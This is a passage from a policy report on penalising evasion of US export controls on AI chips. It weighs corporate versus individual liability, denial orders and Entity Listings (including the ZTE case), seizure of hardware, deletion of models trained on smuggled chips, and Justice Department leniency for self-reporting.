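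BIS can limit this harm by reserving the largest fines for deliberate or reckless sellers, as its guidance already does in part. But a seller deceived despite reasonable checks can still face a base penalty equal to the full sale price, which is too harsh for the offence. BIS could cap the penalty for such sellers at their profit and publish the checks that qualify for the cap. These sellers would then gain nothing from the unlawful sale and have less reason to refuse honest customers.

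## Whether to punish the company, the employee or both

In the chip trade, it matters a great deal whether a penalty falls on a company or on the employee who broke the rules. In a simple economic model, it makes no difference which of them is fined, because they can share the cost by adjusting pay. But few employees could pay a fine as large as a server order, and nobody can pass on a prison sentence. Most evasion schemes at solvent companies warrant penalties on both. When the company is a shell, only the people behind it are worth pursuing.

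### Why it might not matter who pays

Suppose a server maker's licensing manager has a one in twenty chance each year of making a mistake that leads to a $200,000 fine. If the law fines the manager, she loses $10,000 a year on average and will want that much more in salary. If the law fines the company, it can require her to repay any fine she causes, and she will again want $10,000 more in salary. Either way, the company pays an extra $10,000 a year, and the manager loses $200,000 if she makes a mistake.

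Economists call this the equivalence principle. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) traces it to Newman and Wright (1990) and Segerson and Tietenberg (1992). It holds only under demanding conditions. The manager must be able to pay the $200,000, and she and the company must know the risk and be free to write and enforce such a contract. Both must still be there when the fine is imposed. The penalty must be monetary, and the chance of getting caught must not depend on who is liable.

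### Where the principle fails

The manager's ability to pay is usually the first condition to fail. Suppose the fine is $10 million and she owns $1 million. If the company is liable for all of it, the government collects $10 million. If the law splits the fine equally, the company pays $5 million, the manager pays her $1 million, and the other $4 million goes uncollected. The company then faces a smaller penalty, so it will spend less on preventing violations. Pommey concludes that a regulator who wants to maximize prevention should put the whole fine on the company, at least when the company has most of the bargaining power. Earlier models did not produce this result because they assumed that the company would always leave the employee with enough money to pay.

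Contractors create the same problem. Pommey cites evidence that large manufacturers contract out hazardous work to small firms with few assets, which protects the manufacturers' own assets from claims. A server supplier could similarly leave its riskiest deliveries to a reseller with few assets.

The company may "indemnify" its staff by paying their fines and legal costs. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, cite a survey in which 98 per cent of US firms with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for directors and officers. State laws exclude wilful crimes from such cover, but the exclusion often does not apply because most settlements contain no admission of wrongdoing. Companies also need not tell the government what they have paid. If the company wanted the illegal sale, it can therefore treat the employee's penalty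 as one of the costs of making it.

Delay is another reason corporate fines can fail. Applied Materials paid its penalty in 2026 for a practice that began about five years earlier. Investors who sold their shares in between could keep what they gained from the practice, while later shareholders bore the fine. An executive who expects to retire or change jobs before investigators arrive has little reason to care what the company will eventually owe.

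Finally, the company may disappear if its owner pays out the profit and starts again under a new name. Successor liability helps only if investigators can connect the two firms and the new one has assets to seize.

### When employees should face punishment too

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that a government can have reason to punish employees even if their company already pays for all the harm they do, because the company often can't punish them severely enough to make them careful.

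In their example, an employee has a 4 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and lowers the chance to 1 per cent. The average harm falls from $20,000 to $5,000, a reduction of $15,000, which is much more than the care costs.

The company cannot observe how careful the employee is. The most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wages of about $32,000. Taking care reduces the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee. Taking care costs $2,000, so the employee is careless even though the company is liable for all the harm.

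Suppose the government also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. The employee now stands to lose about $133,000 in wages and fines, so the same three-point reduction in the chance of an accident is worth $4,000 to the employee, who therefore takes care. The government can collect money that the company cannot, because it can threaten to jail people who don't pay. A person facing jail will borrow from relatives to pay.

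Even a careful employee has a 1 per cent chance of an accident and will want $1,000 more in pay to cover the risk of being fined. The company would then bear an average cost of $6,000 for an average harm of $5,000. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability to $400,000, so that its liability and the employee's fine together equal the harm. The company would prefer this to a system without employee fines, because careful employees save it more in damages than they cost in extra wages.

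If an employee has too little money for any fine to deter them, Polinsky and Shavell would add prison, provided its cost to society is low enough. They would punish the employee only for falling below a standard of care, but hold the company strictly liable. Employees who meet the standard then escape punishment completely, which gives them a strong reason to meet it, so the government seldom has to imprison anyone. But courts make mistakes, so nervous employees may turn down lawful and worthwhile business.

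Employees can make a lot of money from chip smuggling. If a sales director would earn a $400,000 commission on an order from a front company and had a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $4 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the commission. Few sales directors have that much money, so the case for prison is strong.

The argument for reducing the company's liability applies less well to deliberate evasion, because it assumes that the company pays staff for a risk they cannot avoid. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that employees can avoid deliberate wrongdoing, so a company that doesn't want it will not pay them for the risk. On this reasoning, a company's penalty for smuggling should stay the same even if its sales director has also paid a fine.

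### How strict liability can discourage audits

Smuggling, unlike most accidents, is hidden, and the best evidence of it may come from the company's own audit. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, gave the standard account of how strict liability can discourage a company from looking for such evidence.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with numbers that fit a server maker. Without audits, employees make five unlawful sales a year and the government discovers one in five. With audits, employees are more afraid and make three, but the audits leave evidence that investigators can obtain, so the government discovers half of them. Suppose the fine is $10 million per discovered sale.

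Without audits, the company makes five unlawful sales a year, each with a 1/5 chance of a $10 million fine, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. With audits, it makes three such sales, each with a 1/2 chance of the same fine, so it expects to pay $15 million plus the cost of the audits. The company therefore saves money by not auditing, although audits would prevent two unlawful sales a year. A fine ten times as large strengthens this incentive, because the company would expect to pay $100 million in fines without audits and $150 million with them.

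The result depends on how well audits deter unlawful sales. If audits reduced those sales to one, the expected fines would fall to $5 million, and the company would gain from any audit programme that cost less than that. The result also depends on the authorities obtaining what the company finds, which they often can through a subpoena or an employee who talks.

The remedy is to fine a company less if it audits properly. In the example, if such a company pays $4 million per discovered sale and $1 million a year for audits, its total cost is $7 million, against $10 million for a company that does not audit. Arlen and Kraakman would keep some penalty, because a company that faced none would neglect precautions that a court cannot easily assess, such as how it rewards its sales staff. Strict liability works well for those precautions. For example, holding back commission until someone has verified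 the buyer makes smuggling less attractive without increasing the company's chance of a fine.

BIS follows part of this advice by giving credit for a good compliance programme, but it sets no fixed discounts, so a company cannot calculate how much its audits will save it. Reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations applies the same principle to what happens after an audit.

### The case for punishing the company

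The strongest argument for penalizing the company, even when prosecutors can convict an employee, starts from the premises that justify holding a company liable for rogue employees: the company sets pay, runs the internal checks and receives the revenue. The argument also relies on two further premises.

1. The company can usually pay far more than any employee.
2. It can supervise its staff more cheaply than the government can.

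A penalty on the company removes the profit from evasion and gives the owners a reason to use controls that only they can operate. But a shell company cannot pay, and a company that can supervise its employees cheaply may still not look for violations if finding them could expose it to liability, a problem Arlen identified.

Coffee (1981) made the main objection to fining companies in *No Soul to Damn*. When detection is unlikely, a fine large enough to deter may exceed everything the company owns, which Coffee called the "deterrence trap". Even if the company can pay, the fine also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders lose first, then lenders. If the company cuts costs, workers lose their jobs, and if it faces little competition, customers pay higher prices. Judges know this and impose smaller fines. In the major American price-fixing case over electrical equipment, the average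 corporate fine was $16,550.

Large fines can also lead innocent companies to settle. In Coffee's example, a company with a 10 per cent chance of losing a $30 million case should rationally settle for $2.5 million, even if the case is frivolous.

Coffee's solution was an "equity fine", which the company pays in new shares to a fund for crime victims. Suppose a company with 100 million shares worth $100 each is fined $1 billion. It issues 10 million new shares to the fund, and the existing shareholders' stake falls to about 91 per cent. The company keeps its cash, so it has less reason to close a factory. Managers with stock options still lose money, and they risk the fund selling its block of shares to a hostile bidder. The fine still reduces the value of the shareholders' investment, although they did not make the decision that led to it.

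Coffee's objection is strongest when the penalty far exceeds the profit and the company is not rich enough to absorb the penalty but too large to be a mere front.

Charging only individuals can still hurt shareholders. When prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder but not the company, its shares lost more than $6 billion in value, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). Some of that loss may reflect fear of later penalties on the company.

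### The case for punishing people

The argument for personal punishment starts inside the company.

1. A company acts only when somebody decides to act.
2. That person is weighing a commission, a promotion or the risk of dismissal, which may have little to do with what is good for the company.
3. The person usually gains much less from the sale than the company does, so a smaller penalty can outweigh the gain.
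4. An employer can repay a fine, but it cannot serve an employee's sentence.

The threat of prison therefore affects an employee's decision in a way that a corporate fine may not. An employer could offer a very large salary to compensate for the risk, but many people would refuse, and the payment would be evidence.

Punishing only individuals risks sending junior employees to prison rather than the executives who put pressure on them. Coffee describes a division manager who can win a foreign arms contract only with a bribe, and who thinks a conviction would be three times as bad as losing the job. If the chance of conviction is 25 per cent and the chance of dismissal for losing the contract is 75 per cent, the two threats are equal. Slightly more pressure from above would lead the manager to pay the bribe. If the company faced no penalty, senior executives could keep up the pressure, express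 shock when a manager was arrested and appoint another.

Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that American enforcement encourages companies to blame their employees. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a company's culpability and the credit for its compliance programme both depend heavily on whether top managers took part in the offence. The company therefore gains by showing that a "wayward" subordinate was responsible, and its lawyers may help prosecutors build the case against that person. A company may then spend just enough on compliance to shift the blame, after which it has less reason to be careful.

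The chip cases provide only limited support for the worry that junior employees will be made scapegoats, since prosecutors have mostly charged founders, owners and managers. Cadence is a closer example, because it dismissed a sales manager and an account executive even though more senior people had also known troubling facts about the customer. But the account executive had helped hide the customer's identity, so dismissing that employee was not scapegoating, even if someone more senior escaped punishment.

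### The case for punishing both

Punishing both the company and the employee makes up for weaknesses in punishing only one. A fine on the company may not stop a salesperson who expects to collect a bonus and leave, while imprisoning the salesperson leaves the company with the profit and the same sales targets. On the practical side, Coffee adds that the same evidence can convict both and that each has something to gain by testifying against the other.

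Mullin and Snyder give another reason to punish employees when the company wants the crime. The company must pay an employee extra to commit it, so the government can seize more money from an employee of a criminal company than from an employee of an honest one. A penalty on employees therefore falls more heavily on criminal companies. It also lets the government reduce the fine on the company without weakening deterrence, which makes a mistaken fine less likely to bankrupt an honest business.

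The objection to punishing both is that the combined penalties can be excessive. An honest compliance officer who risks prison for a misjudgement will demand more pay or reject every buyer in Malaysia, and a company that also faces a ruinous fine will reject those buyers too. In a one-person company, both fines come from the same person's money. Shared guilt may also lead a company and its staff to protect each other. Hamdani and Klement find that penalties harsh enough to threaten a professional firm's survival, like those that followed the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring within the firm.

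These objections favour separate tests for the two penalties. A prison sentence should require proof that the person knew the sale was unlawful, as it does under ECRA. The company should always lose its profit from the sale, and any further penalty should depend on how well it supervised its staff.

### Tools that link the two

Executives who never joined a smuggling scheme but were paid for its results can escape both prison and the cost of a corporate fine, which falls on shareholders. Four tools can reach these executives.

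A clawback requires executives to return pay they have already received. American stock-exchange rules make listed companies recover bonuses based on misstated accounts, even from executives who were not at fault, but the rules do not cover export violations as such. In 2023 the Justice Department began a three-year pilot program that let companies settling criminal cases reduce their fines by the amount of pay they recovered. A clawback could recover pay from a chief operating officer who set steep sales targets and never asked who was buying, even without proof that the officer knew of any violation.

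Recovering an executive's bonus is a weak deterrent by itself. If an executive earns a $3 million bonus from illegal sales and has a 10 per cent chance of having to return it, the bonus is still worth $2.7 million on average. Companies can make recovery easier by holding back part of the bonus for five years, the usual limitation period for export cases, but the executive can still lose only the bonus. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) also doubts that civil liability and pay arrangements have much effect on managers.

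A ban on holding office takes away future income, so it can hurt an executive who has already spent the bonus. British courts can disqualify a company director for up to 15 years, and the EU's sanctions directive lists disqualification from leading positions among the penalties available to member states. Such a ban matters most to someone with a career to lose, because the owner of a small reseller can list a relative on the company register instead and keep running the business.

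Mullin and Snyder show that bans on indemnity usually do more harm to honest companies than to criminal ones. Honest employees are sometimes penalised by mistake, and a company that cannot cover their penalties must pay all its employees more to accept the risk. The exception is when prosecutors need a witness. For example, an offer to reduce an employee's fine from $200,000 to $50,000 in return for testimony is worthless if the company will pay either sum. A sensible rule would forbid companies to repay fines for wilful or reckless violations but let them cover honest mistakes. Settlements could also include a specific ban on indemnity, as several with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done by 2005.

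Certification requires a named executive to sign a statement about the company's compliance. Since 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. A chip seller's chief executive could similarly certify each year that staff had identified the ultimate owner of every buyer above a certain size. An executive who had never asked whether staff had done this could not honestly sign. The statement would have to be specific enough to check, since a general promise of "effective compliance" is almost impossible to prove false. Certification also risks scapegoating, because executives will ask subordinates to sign similar certificates and later blame them for any error.

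### Three offenders

The following hypothetical companies have each made an unlawful sale of AI hardware.

| Offender | Sale | Profit | What the company can pay | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chipmaker with weak checks | $300 million | $150 million | Billions | Nobody for certain, but sales staff ignored warning signs |
| Server firm deceived by its own executives | $300 million | $30 million | $1 billion | Two executives |
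| Reseller created for one shipment | $20 million | $5 million | $100,000 | The owner and a financier |

The chipmaker is the best target for a large corporate penalty because it chose to spend little on checks and can pay without laying anyone off. If the chance of a penalty is 40 per cent, Becker's condition requires a penalty above $375 million. BIS could impose that much only by treating the case as egregious, which it can do when a company has ignored warning signs. Nobody acted wilfully, so prison is not an option, and prosecuting a salesperson would be scapegoating. The executives who set the compliance budget should lose bonuses tied to the sale and have to certify the new checks.

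At the server firm, prison for the two executives matters most, since they made the decision and hid it from their colleagues. The firm should give up its $30 million profit either way. If it also had to pay $600 million however hard its auditors had worked, other firms would learn that audits don't protect them. A further penalty is fair if the board paid the executives for rapid sales growth, let them overrule the compliance team or had reason to be more careful. Super Micro is the obvious real parallel if prosecutors prove their case. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that the company had broken export rules before, over Iran. That history weakens any claim that it was only a victim.

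A fine on the reseller would collect almost nothing, so the main threats are prison for the owner and seizure of the servers or the payment. But somebody also had to finance $15 million of hardware. Pommey finds that two partners with limited money will leave the profit with whichever of them the regulator penalises less. The best policy is therefore to divide the penalty almost equally, with somewhat more on the richer partner. If prosecutors can prove that the financier knew the plan, they should pursue both the financier and the owner, because otherwise the financier can keep the profit and hire another owner for the next shipment.

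## Cutting offenders off from chips and markets

Unlike a fine, which takes money a company already has, an exclusion sanction takes away something the company needs to keep trading, such as American chips, export licences or government customers. The threat is strongest against an established company that depends on American technology. It has little effect on a shell company, and a government will hesitate to use it on a company whose products it needs.

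### Who can exclude a company, and on what evidence

A denial order is the most severe of these sanctions. It bars offenders from taking part in exports subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from supplying them with goods the EAR cover. An Entity Listing restricts only what others send to the listed party, and BIS can license individual shipments. Only foreign persons can be listed, and the listing is officially a precaution and not a punishment.

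Federal agencies can also stop buying from a company ("debarment"), and a supplier can simply refuse to sell.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Proof needed | Length | Reach | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial order after a conviction | BIS | A conviction for an export offence or certain related crimes | Up to 10 years | Companies and individuals, and affiliates after notice | Appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS |
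| Denial order in a civil case | BIS | A settlement, or proof that a violation more likely than not occurred | Set in the order | Same | Hearing before an administrative law judge, then the under secretary; companies that settle usually waive this |
| Temporary denial order | BIS's head of export enforcement | Evidence of an imminent or continuing violation | Up to 180 days, renewable | Same | Appeal to an administrative law judge, who advises the under secretary |
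| Entity Listing | Committee of government departments | Reasonable cause to see a significant risk to national security or foreign policy | No end date | Foreign companies and individuals; affiliates generally need their own listing | Written request to the committee |
| Loss of a licence | BIS | No fixed standard | Permanent, or until BIS restores it | The licence holder | Appeal to the under secretary |
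| Debarment from federal contracts | A federal agency, on behalf of all of them | A conviction, or proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred | Usually up to 3 years | Companies, individuals and affiliates | Written objection to the agency, then a federal court |
| Supplier's refusal | The supplier | None | As long as the supplier likes | Anyone | Only through the contract, if there is one |

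BIS can issue a temporary denial order before its target has had a chance to respond. According to the agency's *Penalties* page, it can renew the order for up to a year at a time if there is a pattern of repeated violations. Repeated renewals can therefore keep an order in force for several years. BIS issued a temporary denial order against the Russian airline Aeroflot in April 2022 and kept renewing it.

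BIS also needs little proof to add a company to the Entity List. In November 2026, it listed Megaspeed and six related companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred. By default, BIS will refuse any licence to supply the seven companies.

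One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will pursue every legal avenue. Its options may be limited, because Congress exempted listing decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company has to show that the government clearly exceeded its powers. The Hong Kong clothing maker Esquel made that argument after BIS listed its Xinjiang subsidiary over forced labour, but in 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

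A low standard of proof does not guarantee a quick listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted for months to list Megaspeed but that "commerce has the pen", Stanciuc reports. A majority vote of the committee is supposed to be enough, but the Commerce Department, which chairs it, can apparently delay a listing that most members support. By then, Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures that Liang cites. The listing makes spare parts harder to get but does not recover the chips already imported.

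Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list 17 months earlier. A supplier can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, so refusal is the quickest of these sanctions, but it binds only that supplier. Megaspeed's large imports of Nvidia chips after the cut-off suggest that it had other sources.

### How BIS shut ZTE down and let it reopen

ZTE is the main precedent because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a full denial order on a major company and then withdrew it. The Shenzhen company made phones and network equipment with American parts. In 2011 its legal department wrote a memorandum on evading US export controls, and the chief executive approved it, according to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*. ZTE then did hundreds of millions of dollars of business with Iran.

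In early 2016, while under investigation, ZTE set up a "Contract Data Induction Team" to destroy or alter records of its Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement that carried a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000). ZTE also lied to its own outside lawyers, who unknowingly repeated the lies to the government.

BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 but suspended most of the listing's effects within weeks while the company cooperated. A year later ZTE pleaded guilty and settled, admitting 380 violations of the EAR, 96 of them connected with the cover-up. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million for seven years. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order and suspended that too, on condition that ZTE committed no further violations and answered BIS's questions truthfully.

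ZTE had told the government in November 2016 that it was disciplining the staff responsible, and in July 2017 it wrote that it had done so. The two letters covered 39 employees and officials. Some had signed the 2011 memorandum or met the chief executive to discuss further evasion, and three had been on the team that destroyed records.

In February 2018 BIS asked ZTE for these employees' current positions, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described. All but one of the employees had also received their 2016 bonuses, including some whose bonuses ZTE had promised to cut by 30 to 50 per cent.

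ZTE asked why it would risk a sanction that would "effectively destroy the Company" to spare employees a reprimand and the loss of part of a bonus. BIS called the company's reasons irrelevant. BIS also said that $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, so collecting the suspended $300 million probably would not either. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the denial order, which was to run until March 2025.

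Nobody could now lawfully sell ZTE American chips or service the American equipment it already had. On 9 May the company, which employed about 75,000 people, announced that it had ceased its main operations. Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) described a broad impact on ZTE's customers and suppliers. One American supplier, Acacia Communications, earned about 30 per cent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE.

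Four days after ZTE's announcement, President Trump said he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), he acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, and his stated reason was "Too many jobs in China lost". Malay Mail (2018) reported that Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, called it a personal favour to Xi.

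Under the replacement settlement of June 2018, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the new terms. It had to replace the boards of both its sanctioned companies within 30 days and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice-president or higher. It also had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators chosen by BIS and answerable to it for ten years, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order, again suspended.

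After ZTE paid, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the seven-year ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but the final version of that year's defence law instead barred federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment.

### Making a company's survival depend on how it treats its staff

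Most of the ZTE employees worked in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so almost the only way to punish them was to put pressure on the company. But ZTE had little reason of its own to discipline people for carrying out a plan its chief executive had approved. BIS also waited 14 months after the first letter before asking for proof. If it had required payroll records and copies of the reprimands from the start, it would probably have found the problem before the 2017 settlement took effect.

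BIS technically punished ZTE for lying, not for failing to discipline anyone. Requiring honest reports is better than requiring discipline, because local law may prevent a company from dismissing someone or recovering a bonus, as ZTE suggested about some of the bonuses, but the company can always report truthfully what it has done.

The punishment was also out of proportion to the lie. BIS had good reason to distrust ZTE, but a seven-year ban that stopped the work of 75,000 people was hard to defend as a response to how the company had treated 39 employees. BIS could have collected the $300 million first and denied ZTE only certain products, keeping the full ban in reserve. The later removal of senior management was crude too, because it applied to executives whether or not they had joined the scheme. The chief executive who had approved the memorandum had already lost the job in 2016.

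Trump's intervention weakened the threat for other large companies with powerful governments behind them, since they could now hope to negotiate their way out, but small trading firms could not expect to be rescued. ZTE still lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018, so a company that expected a similar rescue would have to expect similar losses.

### Why exclusion might deter when a fine does not

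The argument for exclusion is that it puts the offender's whole business at risk, while the largest civil fines depend on the value of one sale. Suppose a distributor earns $200 million a year from lawful sales of American hardware and could gain $60 million from one smuggling scheme. A seven-year ban would cost it about $970 million in present value at a 10 per cent discount rate. By Becker's condition, the ban deters the scheme if the chance of punishment is above about 6 per cent. A $600 million fine deters it if the chance is above 10 per cent.

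Exclusion also works against a foreign company with no American assets to seize, because suppliers enforce it by refusing to sell.

If the distributor thinks there is a three in four chance that politicians will lift the ban after three months, its expected loss from the ban falls to about $280 million. The ban then deters only if the chance of punishment is above 21 per cent, so it is a weaker threat than the fine.

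ZTE's own conduct is awkward for the argument, because the threat of a huge penalty did not make up for a low chance of discovery. The company was under a suspended order that it believed could destroy it, and it still did not send the reprimands. Perhaps the managers who withheld them expected nobody to check, or did not think about what the company as a whole stood to lose.

### Harm to bystanders and the push for substitutes

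The ZTE ban hurt American suppliers, phone companies that needed repairs, and factory workers who had never heard of the Iranian contracts. Fines hurt bystanders too, but a company can usually pay a fine and keep operating. BIS could reduce the harm by blocking new equipment but letting suppliers continue maintenance for existing customers.

Exclusion also gives a company a strong reason to stop relying on American technology. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and tightened the rules in 2020, Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. The company then invested heavily in Chinese-made chips, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. Exclusion seriously damaged Huawei for several years, but it also gave China's chipmakers a large and committed customer.

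This objection is weaker for AI chips than it first appears, because the general restrictions on China already give Chinese companies the same incentive. It matters more for a distributor in Singapore or Malaysia that could otherwise keep buying lawfully. A ban with an end date and clear conditions for return gives such a company a reason to reform, while a company that expects permanent exclusion has little reason to avoid smugglers.

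### A chipmaker too important to exclude

Suppose BIS found that a dominant American chip designer had knowingly supplied a front company. A full denial order would stop the designer's exports, cut off data centres in allied countries and slow AI development that the US government wants. The designer's executives would know this and might reasonably assume that BIS would never issue such an order.

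The threat could still have some deterrent effect. If a full ban would cost the designer $100 billion, a 1 per cent chance of a ban is an expected loss of $1 billion, more than many of the fines in this field. But no dominant chip designer has faced such a ban, so the 1 per cent is a guess, and executives may assume the chance is zero.

Nvidia's recent history shows how closely the government and such a company can be connected. In November 2026, its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive while investigations continued. Days earlier, the chair had said that the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that the board had received input from "senior levels" of the US government and was confident his return posed no national security risk. That input does not settle whether Nvidia broke any export rule,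 but it makes it harder to imagine the same government shutting down the company's exports.

Threats of smaller exclusions are more believable. In a March 2026 letter, senators asked the Commerce Department to consider suspending all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). This would have cost Nvidia sales without putting it out of business, but it would also have hurt buyers who had done nothing wrong. BIS could more fairly suspend licences only for the customers and sales channels involved in a violation, or bar the responsible executives from export work.

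Nvidia has not been sanctioned, but it has responded to the pressure by forming a board committee on national security and export controls and starting to look for a chief compliance officer. No one knows yet whether these changes will stop any diversion.

### A reseller that can start again

Excluding a reseller created for one $20 million shipment achieves nothing, because it has no future business to lose. Megaspeed, a much larger business, shows how easily a company can change its identity. It was called 7Road International until 2023, and its parent, Swiftdata, is registered at an address where reporters found an interior design firm, Liang writes. BIS listed the old name as an alias, but it cannot list a company that has not yet been created.

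The rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones would cover some successor companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security has postponed it again, to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Even in force, it would not cover a new company that a listed company's owner had registered in a cousin's name.

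A denial order against the owner personally is more useful, since it applies to whatever company the owner runs next. But if the owner could earn $500,000 a year from honest exports, a ten-year ban would cost the owner only about $3 million in present value, less than the $5 million profit from the one shipment. The ban would therefore not deter the owner even if it were certain to be imposed. It is useful mainly because suppliers can check the owner's name against a public list and refuse the next order.

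### Seizing chips and cutting off rented compute

American law already allows prosecutors to seek forfeiture of goods, either after a conviction or in a separate civil case that the owner can contest in court. Seizure is the sanction best suited to compute because it removes the source of the harm. But it works only where the United States or a cooperating government can reach the hardware, so an American forfeiture order has no practical effect on servers already running in Shenzhen.

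Suspending rented compute can work faster. Under the remote-access rule, BIS can refuse an operator the licence it needs to serve a large Chinese customer. An operator that keeps serving the customer without one risks losing its own supply of chips, so it has a strong reason to stop.

The law is less clear for offenders based elsewhere. The rule does not cover a Singapore company caught smuggling unless its ultimate parent is in China or another covered place. An Entity Listing restricts goods sent to the company, but BIS's older advice was that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. A denial order might go further. The order against ZTE barred it from benefiting "in any way" from transactions in exported American goods, but it is uncertain whether this would cover renting an exported chip.

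A general power to make every cloud provider suspend a named offender would need new rules. Such a power is attractive because officials can reverse a suspension or limit it to large training runs, but an offender can open another account under a false name. If the offender is a cloud company, its innocent customers need time to move their data.

### Deleting models trained on smuggled chips

No American export rule expressly lets BIS order a company to delete an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Deletion as a penalty for evasion is therefore still a proposal, and its supporters would probably look for a precedent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

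The FTC has required companies to delete models built with improperly obtained personal data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without proper parental consent, and paid $1.5 million. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed to a similar term in 2023 over its use of facial recognition in stores. All three companies settled, so no court ruled in these cases on how far the FTC's power goes.

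In both situations, a company that kept the model would keep the benefit of breaking the law. But deleting a model trained on someone's photos also protects the people in them, because the model may go on using what it learned from the photos. A model trained on smuggled chips contains nothing from the chips, so the only reason to delete it is to remove the offender's advantage.

That advantage can be large. A Chinese developer that pays $300 million for smuggled servers and expects $1 billion of value from the resulting model stands to gain $700 million, so a $600 million fine alone would never deter it. Deletion alone would deter it only if the chance of losing the whole $1 billion were above 70 per cent. Together, the fine and deletion would put $1.6 billion at risk and lower that threshold to about 44 per cent.

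These figures apply only if the model is deleted before it has earned anything. Export investigations often take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model and used its outputs to train the next one. Weights are also easy to copy, and if the developer has published them, nobody can recall them. Deletion could also be disproportionate, since a developer may have done only a tenth of the training on smuggled chips. A court could reasonably order deletion when unlawful compute was essential to the model, and a payment otherwise.

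An order to delete a model would work best against a developer in the United States or an allied country, where a court can demand records and punish the developer for falsely claiming that the files are gone. If the developer is in China, the American government could more realistically keep the model out of the US market. The Commerce Department can ban technology from foreign adversaries when it threatens national security, as it did in 2024 with software from the Russian company Kaspersky. However, the department would have to justify the ban by the danger of the product, because this power is not meant to punish a developer for how it got its chips.

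## Leniency for self-reporting, monitors and rewards for whistleblowers

Companies often discover their own violations before the government does, so US authorities offer leniency for self-reporting. A company that reports early, cooperates, fixes the problem and identifies the people responsible can usually avoid prosecution and halve its maximum civil penalty. This leniency is too little to persuade a company that expects to escape detection to report, unless one of its employees might report first.

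### The Justice Department's terms

Until 2026, the leniency a company could get for reporting its own crime depended on which part of the Justice Department handled the case. The National Security Division, which prosecutes export crimes, was stricter than the others. Under its 2024 policy, a company that met every condition could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to bring charges if the company meets certain terms. In March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for all corporate crimes except certain antitrust offences. A company that meets the conditions now usually receives a declination, a decision not to prosecute, as Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* explains.

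Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) sets out three paths.

| What the company did | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Reported voluntarily, cooperated fully and repaired the fault, with no aggravating circumstances | A declination, but it must give up its profits and compensate any victims |
| Reported and cooperated, but too late to count as voluntary or with serious aggravating circumstances | A non-prosecution agreement of under three years, a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the guideline range, and no outside monitor |
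| Anything else, including cooperating only after investigators arrive | Whatever prosecutors decide, with at most 50 per cent off the fine |

The Criminal Division's policy of May 2025, on which the department modelled this one, gave companies in the middle row a fixed reduction of 75 per cent. The new range of 50 to 75 per cent is less generous and harder to predict, but it still exceeds the 20 per cent that Cadence received. It would have lowered Cadence's fine from $72.5 million to between $23 million and $45 million.

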